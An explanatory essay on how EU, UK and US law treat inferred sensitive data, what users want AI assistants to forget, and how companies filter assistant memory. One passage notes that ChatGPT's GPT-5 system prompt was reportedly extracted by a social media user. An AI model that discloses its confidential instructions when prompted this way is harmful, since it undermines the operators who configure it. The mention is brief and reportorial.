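The case went back to Austria, where the Supreme Court gave its final judgment in late 2025. Schrems's own organisation, noyb, reports in *Austrian Supreme Court* (2025) that Meta may not avoid Article 9 by arguing that it collects sensitive data unintentionally or cannot technically separate it from the rest. Meta replied that the case concerned old practices and that it no longer uses sensitive data to personalise advertisements, according to bbc.bm. The judges had said they were assessing the situation as it stood in 2020. Schrems started the case in 2014 and won €500 in damages, so an ordinary user is unlikely to follow the same route.

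### The husband, the butcher and the inbox

Under these rulings, an ordinary fact counts as special category data if someone could use it to deduce a listed characteristic of an identifiable person. This is true even if the deduction is wrong or the company does not want it.

The note about Adam's husband is now the easier of the two open cases. The word "husband" and a man's name reveal Adam's sexual orientation at least as clearly as an entry in a Lithuanian declaration would have revealed OT's. OT's case was about publication to the whole internet, but the Court has since applied the same reasoning to data that Meta and a pharmacy held privately, so it could also cover notes an assistant keeps to itself. Asking Adam's permission would solve only half the problem, because the note also reveals something about his husband, for whom Adam cannot consent. Writing "partner" and leaving out the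 name would solve more of it.

The butcher's receipts are a harder case. One reason to count them as sensitive is that halal meat differs from other meat because of a religious rule, much as a medicine differs from other goods because of what it treats. In the pharmacy case, the Court accepted probability instead of certainty, and it did not matter who the medicine was for. So the assistant's maker would gain nothing by arguing that the lamb may be for Adam's husband, because the receipts would then reveal the husband's religion. But many non-Muslims buy from halal butchers, especially where the shop is close or cheap. A single receipt therefore seems too weak to reveal anyone's religion, though a year of weekly orders, with a larger one at the end of Ramadan, probably does.

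The Court has not said how probable a conclusion must be, or whose ability to draw it counts. A clerk who glanced through Adam's email might notice nothing, while a language model could infer a sensitive characteristic by combining the receipts with the dates of his holidays and the way he greets his relatives. If the test is whether data *can* reveal a characteristic, more data may become protected as models get better at guessing, even if the law does not change.

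Suppose the assistant copies all of Adam's email at once so that it can answer questions about it later. The batch will include newsletters, delivery notices and perhaps a letter from a hospital. Under the rule on mixtures, the ban would cover the whole batch unless the maker can separate the sensitive items as it collects them or has an exception. Adam's explicit consent could provide an exception for the facts about him, but not for what a friend writes about her own pregnancy. Fetching only the messages needed for a particular request would be legally safer. No ruling has yet applied the rule to an inbox that a user connected by choice, and a court might treat that differently from secretly following people across websites.

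### If almost everything is sensitive

Solove's warning that inference could put nearly all personal data on the list applies to this broad reading. Even the choice of evening for a restaurant booking may reveal that someone is observing a fast. If companies needed an exception for every such fact, users would see so many requests for explicit consent that they would stop reading them, and facts that deserve extra care would get no more than any others. The rule can also defeat its own purpose, because the assistant's maker would have to search Adam's receipts for signs of religion to find out whether they reveal his, although nobody may have been interested in his religion until then.

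This goes further than the Court has. In the Meta case it told the German judges to check whether the data allowed such conclusions, and in the pharmacy case it relied on a specific connection between a product and a state of health. The Court did not hold in any of the four rulings that an ordinary surname on an ordinary customer list is special category data. But it did not define the limit in them either, and a company that misjudges it can face large fines.

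In *The Difficulty of Defining Sensitive Data* (2021), Paul Quinn and Gianclaudio Malgieri propose judging whether data is sensitive mainly by what a company intends to do with it. They think a test based only on what the data could reveal in context would cover too much, because computers can now infer so much from so little. But a company could easily evade a test based only on purpose by denying any interest in, for example, people's religion. They would therefore also treat data as sensitive when it would obviously expose someone in context, whatever the company intends.

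On this approach, the butcher's receipts would be ordinary data while the assistant used them to track a delivery, and would become sensitive once it used them to work out what Adam believes. This fits how people usually think about their privacy, but it fits less well with how people get hurt. A thief who breaks into the assistant's records can misuse them regardless of why the company kept them. A company can also change what it uses the data for, or target advertisements by which butcher people use without ever considering religion. The CJEU has since held explicitly that purpose is irrelevant to the ban, so in the EU this approach would now need new legislation.

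Guidance from the UK's data protection regulator has treated an inference as special category data if a company can draw it with reasonable certainty, draws it deliberately, or treats somebody differently because of it. Any other educated guess does not count, even if it is right. The UK kept the GDPR's list when it left the EU, but its courts do not have to follow CJEU rulings made after 2020, including all four of these.

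A likelihood test has some appeal for assistants because they may already produce the numbers it needs, such as the confidence ratings ChatGPT attached to its conclusions about one user. A maker could apply the rule for special category data above a certain rating and the ordinary rules below it. But a wrong guess can do as much damage as a right one. If an assistant wrongly notes that Adam is a Muslim, anyone who reads the note and discriminates against Muslims will discriminate against him too. This is a good reason for the CJEU's view that accuracy should not matter, at least once somebody has written the guess down.

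Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt would move the argument away from the data and towards the conclusion. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), they propose a duty to justify "high-risk" inferences, by which they mean ones that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions. Before relying on such an inference, a company would have to explain three things:

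- why it is acceptable to draw this conclusion from this data
- why the conclusion is relevant to the purpose or decision
- whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable

The person could then challenge an inference that seemed unreasonable.

In Adam's case, this proposal would direct attention to better questions than the list does. An assistant that plans his meals has a reason to remember that he buys halal meat, but no comparable reason to note that he is a Muslim, because that conclusion adds a risk without helping to plan the meals. A company would also have to justify using his missed rent to predict that he was unreliable. The proposal's weakness is its threshold. An assistant seldom makes one important decision about a user. It makes thousands of small ones, such as what to mention or recommend, and a company could say that each was too minor to need justification.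 No country has adopted the right in this form, and it would probably work better as an addition to the list than as a replacement for it.

### The attempt to narrow Article 9

The European Commission nearly settled the question by changing the law. A draft of its Digital Omnibus, leaked in early November 2025, would have limited most of the Article 9 list to data that *directly* reveals a listed characteristic of a specific person. Data that reveals the characteristic only through comparison or deduction would have had the GDPR's general protection but not Article 9's ban. Genetic and biometric data would have kept their existing protection. The draft would in effect have reversed the rulings. One assistant's memory instructions similarly restrict only information that "directly asserts" certain traits.

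The change would have made the law much easier to apply, because a company could have checked what its records state without considering what someone might infer from them. But it would have removed protection from people who had kept a characteristic to themselves. The ban would apply if Adam told the assistant that he was gay, but it might not if he never mentioned it and the assistant's maker inferred it from clues. Privacy organisations objected strongly, and more than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions signed an open letter against the package as a whole.

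The Commission dropped the change to the list from its official proposal, published on 19 November 2025. It kept a narrower measure, the new exception in Article 9(2)(k) for developing and operating AI systems and models. The exception is meant for *residual* data, which is sensitive data that gets into a system even though the company tried to keep it out.

Under the exception, a company must first take technical and organisational measures to avoid collecting special category data. If it still finds such data in its training data or in the system itself, it must remove that data. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the company must at least prevent the system from using the data to produce outputs and from disclosing it to others.

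This exception suits a model trained on billions of web pages, some of which mention a stranger's illness, but it fits an assistant's memory poorly. A company that records Adam's coeliac disease so that it can suggest suitable recipes is saving the data deliberately and wants it to influence outputs. The exception might help with an occasional note that slips past a memory filter, although a single note is so easy to delete that the company could hardly claim disproportionate effort. For deliberate memory, explicit consent would still be the realistic option.

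In a joint opinion on the package in February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities generally supported an exception for incidental and residual data, but they wanted the text to define the exception's scope more clearly and to require safeguards throughout an AI system's life. Industry groups broadly welcomed the package, since a company that trains on text from the web cannot realistically ask everyone mentioned in it for consent. Civil society groups worried that an exception for "operating" AI would be interpreted too loosely. The word is broad enough that a company might say almost anything an assistant does is part of operating it.

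The national governments want to keep the existing definition of personal data. This matters for inferred attributes too, because the GDPR protects a conclusion about Adam only if it counts as personal data. As of December 2026, the list and the Court's reading of it still apply in full, so a company that designed its assistant around the leaked draft would be breaking current law.

### How American states treat inferences

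Most American states with a general privacy law define sensitive data partly as data "revealing" certain characteristics, which sounds like the GDPR. Many of those laws do not explain whether a deduction is enough. Colorado does. The rules under its Privacy Act, in force since July 2023, define "sensitive data inferences" as inferences that a company makes from personal data, alone or in combination with other data, and uses to indicate any of the following:

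- racial or ethnic origin
- religious beliefs
- a health condition or diagnosis
- sex life or sexual orientation
- citizenship or citizenship status

In the rules' example, location data showing a visit to a mosque becomes sensitive as religious data when somebody uses it to infer the visitor's beliefs. Similarly, the assistant would make a sensitive inference if it noted from Adam's receipts that he is probably a Muslim, but not if it only stored them unread.

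A company in Colorado needs consent to process such an inference, with a narrow exception for people over 13. Under that exception, the purpose must be obvious to a reasonable consumer, and the company must use the inference only for the purpose it has disclosed. It may not share the inference with anyone, including its service providers, and it must permanently delete the inference and the underlying personal data within 24 hours. An assistant might meet these conditions for an inference it draws and forgets within one conversation, if its maker runs its own computers. It could not meet them for an inference it stores in memory, because memory is meant to last longer than a day.

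In published guidance, Washington's attorney general says that a record of someone buying toilet paper or deodorant is not health data under state law merely because it relates to the body. But if a shop uses purchases to give customers a "pregnancy prediction score", the score is health data even though none of the purchases was. This is close to Colorado's approach and narrower than the CJEU's. In Europe, the purchases themselves could count if they made the pregnancy easy enough to deduce, even if the shop never calculated a score.

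The table applies several of these rules to the halal butcher.

| Rule or proposal | The assistant stores the receipts and draws no conclusion | The assistant notes that Adam is probably a Muslim |
|---|---|---|
| CJEU's reading of the GDPR | Sensitive if they make his religion possible to deduce | Sensitive, even if wrong |
| Leaked Digital Omnibus draft | Not sensitive | Unclear, since the note states a trait that he never stated |
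| UK regulator's guidance | Sensitive only if his religion is reasonably certain | Sensitive, because the inference is deliberate |
| Colorado | Not a sensitive inference | Sensitive, and needs consent |

The American approach is easier for a company to follow because the company knows which conclusions its system has written down, though it may not know which ones the system has used. A language model can take the receipts into account when it suggests a restaurant without ever producing the word "Muslim", and a regulator in Colorado would then have to show that the model had made an inference. The European test avoids this problem because it depends on what the data could reveal, but it also covers a great deal of data that nobody will ever misuse.

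California's attorney general said in a 2022 opinion that people's right to see their personal information includes inferences that a company has generated internally to build a profile of them. The company does not have to disclose how it reached those inferences. If an assistant's profile of Adam listed a religion, he could therefore find out by asking to see his information.

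## What people themselves consider sensitive

People's own views of what is sensitive overlap only partly with the legal lists. When researchers ask people to rate kinds of data, they put passwords and account numbers at the top and religion near the bottom, though Convention 108 listed religion as sensitive in 1981. When asked what they wish an AI assistant would forget, people mention illness and debt, but also loneliness, trouble with friends and feeling like a failure.

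### Rating facts one at a time

The older evidence comes from surveys in which people rate many types of data. For *Information Sensitivity Typology* (2017), Milne, Pettinico and colleagues ran a national consumer survey about 52 types of information. They measured how much physical, psychological, monetary and social risk people saw in each type, how sensitive people found it overall and how willing they were to provide it. They then grouped types with similar risks into six clusters: basic demographics, personal preferences, contact information, community interaction, financial information and secure identifiers. Some groups of consumers saw more risk than others, but the order of the clusters stayed the same.

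Separating the kinds of risk is useful because they call for different protection. Adam's bank card number and his remark about feeling like a failure might get the same overall score, but a thief could use the number to empty his account, while the remark could embarrass him in front of a colleague. Encrypting the assistant's records would help against the thief but wouldn't stop the assistant from bringing up the remark at the wrong moment.

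For *Internet users' perceptions of information sensitivity*, Schomakers, Lidynia and colleagues asked 592 German internet users in February 2018 how sensitive they found 40 types of data. They converted the answers to a 10-point scale and compared them with an earlier survey of Americans and Brazilians, which covered 32 of the same types. The Americans gave the highest ratings on average (6.95), followed by the Germans (6.68) and the Brazilians (5.55). But all three groups ranked the types in a very similar order. The German ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the American one and 0.87 with the Brazilian one, where 1 would be a perfect match.

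Participants in Germany rated passwords the most sensitive, at 9.26, and a pet's name the least, at 2.96. The researchers sorted the types of information into three groups by their ratings.

| Group in the German survey | Examples outside Article 9 | Examples that Article 9 covers |
|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | Passwords, bank account numbers, passport number | DNA profile; fingerprint, when used to identify someone |
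| Medium | Credit score, home address, income | Medical history, medication, sexual preference |
| Less sensitive | Shopping behaviour, occupation, name of pet | Political affiliation, religion |

The facts on the European list therefore fall into all three groups, and religion ranked just above height, hair colour and the name of a pet. Respondents seem to have thought mostly about theft and fraud, but not very carefully, since they ranked a pet's name low even though websites often ask for it as a security question.

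Average ratings can also hide the concerns of the people with the most to lose. Most people in a representative sample belong to their country's largest religion or to none, and they may have little to fear if others find out. The European list exists largely to prevent discrimination, so a low average rating is a poor reason to remove religion from it. The survey is better evidence that the list leaves out information nearly everybody worries about, such as account numbers.

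Some ratings differed by country. Americans rated their social security number as the most sensitive type, while Germans, who use theirs much less, put it eighth. Nobody has tested whether the differences between the surveys are statistically significant, and three Western countries are not enough to establish a worldwide consensus. The larger problem is that respondents rated each type without knowing who would receive it or why.

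### What people wanted an assistant to forget

In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked people about their experiences with AI instead of giving them a ready-made list. They used the recruitment website Prolific to find adults in the United States who had used an AI chatbot for at least a month and had at some point wanted it to forget something they had told it. Each person described one to three such incidents, including what they had been doing, how they had expected the AI to treat the information, when they realised they wanted it forgotten, and what worried them about its being remembered. The researchers asked people not to repeat the sensitive message itself and disabled copying and pasting to discourage AI-written answers. After removing eight responses without any meaningful description, they had 179 incidents from 146 people.

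The researchers categorised each incident by the kind of information the person wanted forgotten, rather than by the harm the person feared. Three of them independently labelled the same 30 incidents, compared their labels and agreed on 14 categories. Two of them then applied these categories to the remaining incidents, giving an incident several labels where necessary. A fifteenth category, stigmatised or taboo activities, emerged during this process. No new category appeared after the first 96 participants, so the researchers recruited 50 more people as a check, and the 15 categories still sufficed.

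Finally, the two researchers independently recoded the incidents using the finished categories. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was 0.83. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A score of 0.83 is high, but both coders had helped refine the definitions and had met regularly to settle unclear cases, so people new to the categories might agree less.

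Xu and colleagues don't treat the frequency of each category as an estimate of how common that concern is, because they deliberately recruited people who had something they wanted forgotten, and each person could report up to three incidents. The survey therefore can't show what share of users regret telling an assistant about their debts, or whether more users regret that than regret mentioning their religion. It also misses anything people had forgotten about or never recognised as a problem. It does show that real users have wanted each of these 15 kinds of information forgotten.

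The table matches the categories to the European list.

| Category | Examples | Does Article 9 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal identifying information | Names, addresses, account information | Generally no |
| Health information | Diagnoses, medication, therapy | Yes |
| Financial information | Income, debt, rent | No |
| Legal and administrative proceedings | Lawsuits, immigration, custody | No, though criminal convictions have their own rule in Article 10 |
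| Professional identity and career-sensitive information | Job searches, performance issues | No |
| Intimate body and sexual information | Sexual activity, pregnancy | Yes, as sex life or health |
| Romantic and intimate relationships | Crushes, cheating, breakups | Only if it reveals sex life or sexual orientation |
| Family and close-relation information | Children, parents, close friends | Only if it reveals a listed fact about someone |
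| Risky interpersonal relationships | Conflict with friends, coworkers or neighbours | No |
| Emotionally vulnerable disclosure | Loneliness, shame, despair | Only if it reveals something about health |
| Negative self-image | Feeling unattractive, incompetent or unsuccessful | Only if it reveals something about health |
| Adverse life events and traumatic experiences | Abuse, bereavement, eviction | Partly, for example injuries |
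| Stigmatised or taboo activities | Drug use, adult-content work, rule-breaking | Partly, for example addiction |
| Cultural and ethnic background | Race, ancestry, heritage | Yes, as racial or ethnic origin |
| Ideological beliefs | Religion, party preference, activism | Yes |

Only four of the 15 categories fall mainly under Article 9: health, intimate information, ethnic background and beliefs. Identifiers, finances and legal proceedings are mostly outside it, but other rules cover parts of them, such as California's entries on identification numbers and account details. Four others are harder to match to a legal category: negative self-image, emotional vulnerability, career-sensitive facts and difficult relationships with friends or coworkers.

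These four differ from most of the facts on the legal list, such as religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation, which a person shares with a group. A quarrel with a friend or a night of despair is an episode in one person's life, so there is little reason for a law against discrimination to cover it. The episode may also be over by the next morning. If an assistant keeps a note about it for a year, the note can make a passing mood look like part of the person's character.

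The survey also suggests that a topic can be too broad a category for deciding what is sensitive. Someone may be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in technology, but not that they are looking for another job while still employed. A filter that saved or dropped everything about work would get one of these facts wrong.

### Adam's facts on the users' list

Adam's remark that he feels like a failure at work was hard to place in any law, but here it belongs under negative self-image, and probably under emotional vulnerability as well. Xu and colleagues limit the mental side of their health category to "clinically meaningful" conditions, so nobody has to decide whether one bad evening is an illness before protecting the remark. His missed rent is also on the users' list, under financial information.

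His union meetings, by contrast, are clearly on the European list, but union membership does not appear among the 15 categories or their published examples. Genetic and biometric data don't appear there either. The closest fit for the meetings might be activism, which comes under ideological beliefs, but many people join a union for legal advice.

People may still care about these facts. Relatively few American workers belong to a union, and people rarely give a chatbot their fingerprints. About 70% of the participants were white, so the survey may also have captured little of what worries ethnic minorities. An American survey is therefore weak evidence for removing items from a European list, though it can show what the list is missing.

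People also differ in which of the 15 categories they would protect. Xu and colleagues built Fence, a prototype that keeps chosen categories out of an assistant's memory, and tried it with 15 people. Four chose to protect every category. One participant wanted the assistant to remember their professional background so they wouldn't have to explain it again. Another compared AI to a stranger and saw little need to hide race or religion, which a stranger could easily learn anyway. This reasoning may also help explain why religion ranked so low in Germany.

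One participant who used AI to write fiction pointed out that a character's traumatic past would match a sensitive category, but the writer would want the assistant to remember it for the next chapter. Knowing the category of a text is not always enough to tell whose life it describes or what the user wants done with it.

### What people hold back and what they type

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27 and mostly students, about memory in assistants such as ChatGPT. The interviewees were generally happy for an assistant to remember things that helped with a task, such as how they format code or the key points of a textbook. They preferred to withhold identity and bank card numbers, contact details, a permanent home address and political views. Several also wanted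 to protect their unpublished research. No law in the earlier comparison lists this as sensitive, but a doctoral student could lose years of work if it leaked.

Interviewees objected more to an assistant making inferences about them than to it storing their information. One compared being the subject of these inferences to "running naked". Interviewees wanted to know what the assistant had concluded about them and to be able to delete it, and one wanted to see how confident the assistant was. Under the EU's reading of the law, a conclusion about someone's health or religion can be special category data. These users would also want to see conclusions about their habits and profession.

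Many of the people interviewed misunderstood how an assistant's memory works. Some believed that it remembers things only within one conversation, while others thought their chats became part of the model's training data. These beliefs affect what people say is sensitive. Someone who expects a remark to disappear when the conversation ends has little reason to worry about it, but might answer differently after learning that it could be stored for years. The group was small, young and well educated, so the interviews are more useful for finding concerns than for estimating how many people share them.

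Records of real conversations can show how often sensitive subjects come up. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) studied WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. The researchers ran commercial software on 5,000 English conversations, one per internet address, to detect personally identifiable information, such as names and email addresses. The software found some in more than 70% of the sample, even though WildChat's compilers had already tried to remove it.

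That figure overstates how much people reveal about themselves. Most of it was names of people and organisations, and many of the names came from stories, where it is often impossible to know whether a character is real. The researchers were more surprised to find personal details in nearly half of the translation requests. People may have pasted in whole letters and documents without thinking of them as disclosures.

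Mireshghallah and colleagues then had GPT-4 label the same conversations for sensitive topics that such software misses, from drug habits to job applications. Almost 15% of the conversations touched on one of these topics. Health came up in 4.1%, and politics or religion in 0.7%. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, about 87% of the labels were correct.

These percentages describe a particular group of users. People may have chosen WildChat because it hid their activity from OpenAI, which would inflate the amount of erotic writing. The conversations also predate the memory features that assistants have now. The researchers chose the topics, so the study measures what people disclose, not whether they consider it sensitive.

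Germans surveyed ranked passport numbers among the most sensitive facts, but the researchers dropped them from their count because nearly all of the software's detections were mistakes. They found one real passport number. Designers who relied only on sensitivity ratings might put most of their effort into facts that users rarely type, and miss the letter about a divorce that somebody pasted in for translation.

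### Who receives the fact, and on what terms

Asking whether a debt is sensitive leaves out most of what a person would need to know to answer. *Contextual integrity*, a theory by the American philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, describes what is missing. According to this theory, privacy means that information flows by the norms of the setting in which somebody shared it. To describe a flow, one has to specify five things:

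- the subject, who is the person the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the terms of transmission, such as a promise of confidentiality or a limit on what the recipient may do

In an example from Bit by Bit's *Privacy*, most patients accept that a doctor passes their medical file to a colleague who is also treating people, but they would object to the doctor selling that file to marketers. The subject, sender and type of information are the same in both cases, but the recipient and the terms of sharing differ.

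The same analysis applies to Adam's missed rent. When he uploads his landlord's letter, he is the subject and the sender, and the assistant is the recipient. The type of information is a debt, and the unspoken terms are that the assistant will help him reply. If the assistant's maker later uses the debt to show him advertisements for expensive loans, it breaks those terms, even though the information never left the company. A category list covers only one of the five parts, the type of information, so it cannot distinguish between these two uses.

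This theory is unusually difficult to apply to assistants because a single recipient plays many roles. Adam tells his doctor about his illness and his bank about his debts, and each has fairly settled norms about what to do with that knowledge. He discusses both with the assistant, then asks it for help with a speech. There is no long-established norm about what information an assistant may carry over from one subject to another.

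Martin and Nissenbaum (2016), in *Measuring Privacy*, tested how much context matters by asking 569 people to rate how well different situations met their expectations of privacy. They used *factorial vignettes*, short descriptions of a situation in which researchers systematically vary the details, and changed who received the data and what the recipient used it for. For information that people call sensitive, the ratings depended heavily on both.

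This suggests that people in the older surveys were partly rating situations they had imagined. When asked about "medical history", one respondent might picture a hospital and another an insurance company. Schomakers and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in their own study. People in different countries still produced very similar rankings, perhaps because they imagined similar situations.

The experiment also tested a well-known division of the public into privacy "fundamentalists", "pragmatists" and the "unconcerned". These labels affected the ratings much less than context did. Even the unconcerned, on average, judged that the situations did not meet their expectations, and people in all three groups largely agreed on what counted as a violation. Companies often answer privacy complaints by offering more settings. If people mostly agree that an assistant's use of information is wrong,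 ruling it out for everyone makes more sense than giving each user a setting.

In *What Is It About Location?* (Martin and Nissenbaum, 2020), a nationally representative sample of 1,500 people rated situations in which somebody collected a person's location data. The situations varied by who collected the data, how long they collected it, where it came from and what they inferred from it. Respondents reacted much more strongly when the data identified a meaningful place, such as home or work, than when it gave GPS coordinates. The length of the tracking stopped mattering once the description included an inference, so people who object to long tracking may be objecting to what it reveals. Respondents most disliked collection by data brokers, companies that gather and sell personal information.

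California's list of sensitive information includes precise location, but these results suggest that such a category can leave out what bothers people. An assistant could learn from a calendar entry that Adam spent Tuesday at a hospital without having his coordinates. However, neither experiment was about AI assistants, and people who rate imaginary situations may be more or less accepting in the middle of a real task.

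### Can anyone write such rules down?

The obvious objection to contextual integrity is that it is hard to apply. With 15 types of information, five recipients and five purposes, a company would have 375 combinations to decide on before considering the subject or the sender. An assistant also lacks much of the context, such as whether a colleague is standing behind Adam or whether he shares his account with his husband. In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, Nissenbaum says she aims less to lay down explicit rules than to explain what would justify them.

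Enforcement would also be harder. To show that an assistant used Adam's illness inappropriately, a regulator would have to know what he expected, and the company could argue that its users expect something different. Expectations can also weaken. If every assistant uses people's debts to select advertisements, users may come to regard this as normal, and a rule based on current norms would then permit it.

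These difficulties are strong objections to using the full theory as a rule book, but much weaker objections to simple rules that add one or two of the missing parts to a category list. For example, "Do not use health information to choose advertisements" specifies a type of information and a use. An engineer can implement that rule, and an auditor can test it. The vignette experiments suggest that a few such rules would accomplish a lot, since people broadly agree about the worst cases.

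Some rules about context don't require an assistant to recognise anything. For example, it can keep a separate memory for each project, much like the separate memories that the French authorities suggested for agents. Several of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees asked for something like this, including a way to switch between identities. Adam would then have to mention his coeliac disease in every project where food might come up, but a shared memory for the few facts he wants available everywhere would mostly solve that.

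Rules about context work best when the assistant is about to use a fact, because by then it knows the task and the recipient. They help less when it decides what to save, since nobody can predict every later conversation in which a note might appear. Schomakers and colleagues defend their survey on similar grounds, arguing that others can misuse stored information in settings it was never meant for. An assistant deciding what to save can reasonably use a category list instead, provided the list includes what users regret sharing. With a list copied from Article 9, Adam's assistant would be careful with his union meetings but would probably save that he feels like a failure.

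## The categories that assistants are told to keep out of memory

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and Mozilla have each written their own list of categories to keep out of memory, and none of the lists is a copy of Article 9. The lists usually start with health, and some companies have changed theirs more than once. Google's rule for Gemini gives health as its only example, while Mozilla's rule for the Firefox browser has 27 entries.

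### What the companies promise

When OpenAI began testing memory in February 2024, it said it was steering ChatGPT away from "proactively remembering sensitive information, like your health details", unless the user explicitly asked. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives no other example of sensitive information. One of its examples of a useful memory is that the user has a toddler who loves jellyfish, so OpenAI evidently considered facts about people's children acceptable to remember.

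In 2026 OpenAI's help pages differed on whether ChatGPT would remember sensitive information. *Your Year with ChatGPT*, a page about a year-end summary, repeats the 2024 assurance almost word for word in its late August update. The main help page about memory, updated in October, warns that sensitive information "can appear in Memory if you share it with ChatGPT". It advises people to review their settings, or to use a temporary chat for anything they don't want remembered. Both statements can be true, since a company can train a model to avoid something without fully succeeding. But someone who read only the first page would expect ChatGPT to forget his illness and wouldn't know to check.

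The second answer fits better with OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), dated 19 November. If memory is on, ChatGPT can save memories for later chats from conversations that use a person's connected medical records. The notice doesn't require the user to ask for this, and it doesn't exclude health details from what ChatGPT may save.

Around August 2026, Anthropic introduced a new version of Claude's memory, which by default leaves out race, ethnicity, health, politics, religious beliefs, gender identity "and other similar areas". Users can turn on a setting that lets Claude remember such things. According to Anthropic, Claude also offers the setting in a notice the first time it declines to save something sensitive. Once the setting is on, Claude shows a notice whenever it saves sensitive information, and it doesn't go back through older chats. If the user turns the setting off, Claude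 removes the sensitive items it had saved.

Claude does not save government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status to memory, even if the user asks it to. Anthropic also excludes anything that violates its usage policy.

Google's rule for Gemini concerns what it assumes about users rather than what it saves. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) repeats the company's statement that Gemini aims to avoid "proactive assumptions" about sensitive data such as health, and describes mistakes the system still makes. For example, Gemini might confuse the user with somebody else, concluding from a receipt for concert tickets that the user likes heavy metal when the tickets were a present for a brother. It could make the same mistake about Adam's religion from his halal butcher receipts, and Google's statement doesn't make clear whether "sensitive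 data like your health" includes religion.

When the French company Mistral AI added memory to its assistant, then called Le Chat and now Vibe, it said the feature ignored sensitive data, as The Decoder reported in *Mistral integrates MCP support and memory in Le Chat*. But according to Mistral AI's *What is the Memories feature?*, the assistant may remember a peanut allergy so that it can leave peanuts out of recipes. It should not remember social security numbers, banking data, or anything it has only inferred. Users had to consent to the processing of sensitive data before they could use memory, because Mistral said it could not "reliably always distinguish" it from other data.

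Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), effective that November, relied on legitimate interest for ordinary memories and explicit consent for sensitive ones. This split matches the GDPR's structure.

Mistral appears to have changed its rule again on 3 September 2026. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), a machine-written summary of the new terms, reports that the successor feature, Knowledge Base, "will not seek to store sensitive data". The summary is inconsistent about whether a user's explicit consent still creates an exception. Mistral AI's *Memories* says that Knowledge Base stores "a broader range of information" than the old feature. If Mistral still can't reliably recognise sensitive data, Knowledge Base will store some anyway, and without a consent requirement the company might have no legal exception that permits this.

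### The filter in Firefox

Mozilla's rule is easier to examine because Firefox's source code is public. Smart Window, an optional mode of the browser with an AI assistant, builds memories from a person's browsing history and chats. In the code Mozilla had published by January 2026, a language model first reads those records and writes memories of four to ten words, such as "Compares white jeans under $80 at Target". Its instructions already exclude medical, financial, political, religious and private activities. The model then removes duplicates. In a third step, it goes through the remaining statements and drops any that contain sensitive information, which Mozilla divides into four groups:

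- medical matters, from symptoms and treatments to contraception
- money, including salaries, debts, mortgages, taxes and investments
- legal matters, including lawsuits, arrests, visas, divorce and non-disclosure agreements
- politics, religion, ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation and contact or identity details

Mozilla has a separate component that detects fixed kinds of data, such as card numbers, phone numbers and street addresses. It first detected American and Canadian identity numbers, and Mozilla later added French and British ones, including National Health Service patient numbers.

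The filter's instructions include ten examples of sensitive statements, and several are surprisingly mild, such as "Tracks mortgage refinance rates" and "Research about ethnicity demographics in a city." The second doesn't reveal the researcher's ethnicity, and the researcher might be a sociology student. Mozilla has chosen to lose some harmless memories by excluding whole topics, whether or not a statement describes the user.

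The filter can still miss sensitive information because it checks only the short summary, not the records behind it. If the first step reduced a month of reading about coeliac disease to "Cooks gluten-free pasta", the filter would check only that phrase. Mozilla's *Memories in Smart Window* gives "Prefers vegan recipes and cuisine" as an example of an ordinary memory, although for some people veganism is an ethical conviction. The instructions for the first step also call for as many memories as the rules allow, so a lot depends on the later checks.

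Users can't ask Smart Window to save a particular memory, so the filter has no exception for memories they request. Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice* relies on consent when people deliberately provide information and on legitimate interest otherwise. Legitimate interest does not lift the Article 9 ban, so Mozilla would probably need a different legal basis in Europe if the filter missed a health memory based on browsing.

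### The instructions for GPT-5

OpenAI has not published the instructions that determined what GPT-5, released in August 2025, could save in ChatGPT. Dejan's *GPT-5 System Prompt* reproduces a text dated 7 August 2025 and credits a social media user, elder_plinius, with finding it. Models asked for their instructions sometimes invent them, so the wording may not be exact. Langdock, a small vendor, publishes memory rules with very similar headings, which could mean that the text is genuine or only that Langdock borrowed from it. The instructions apply to saved notes, but OpenAI has since rebuilt ChatGPT's memory around summaries.

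Under these instructions, unless the user clearly requests it, ChatGPT may not save information that "directly" asserts personal attributes such as race, religion, political affiliation, union membership, health, sex life, precise location or details of a criminal record. It may still save information that is "not explicitly identifying but is still sensitive". For example, it may note "User frequently engages with LGBTQ+ advocacy content" but not "User is LGBTQ+".

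This distinction has some merit, because a person who reads advocacy content may be a journalist or a worried parent, and a note about what they read is more accurate than a label. But a hostile relative who saw the note would probably infer the label that ChatGPT had left out. The other permitted example, "User is an international student from Taiwan", states where the user comes from and suggests that they hold a student visa. Under the CJEU's broad reading of the GDPR, leaving out the label would not by itself make a note ordinary data.

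Two of the other instructions don't depend on a list of topics. ChatGPT should avoid saving "overly-personal" details that could feel creepy, which might cover much of what people regret sharing. It should also not save information from text that the user wants translated or rewritten. This is sensible because, as Mireshghallah and colleagues observed, people paste in documents full of personal details for translation. If ChatGPT saves nothing from a letter, it doesn't have to decide whether a stranger's divorce mentioned there is sensitive.

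### The company lists next to the law

The table compares three company lists with the legal ones. "Never" means the user cannot make an exception. "Opt-in" means the user can turn on a setting for sensitive topics as a group, and "on request" means the user can ask the assistant to save a particular fact.

| Kind of information | Article 9 | California | Claude | GPT-5 instructions | Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
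| Health | Yes | Yes | Opt-in | On request | Never |
| Race or ethnicity | Yes | Yes | Opt-in | On request | Never |
| Religion | Yes | Yes | Opt-in | On request | Never |
| Politics | Yes | No | Opt-in | On request | Never |
| Union membership | Yes | Yes | Not named | On request | Not named |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes | Not named | On request | Never |
| Gender identity | Not by name | Not by name | Opt-in | Partly, through the "LGBTQ+" example | Never |
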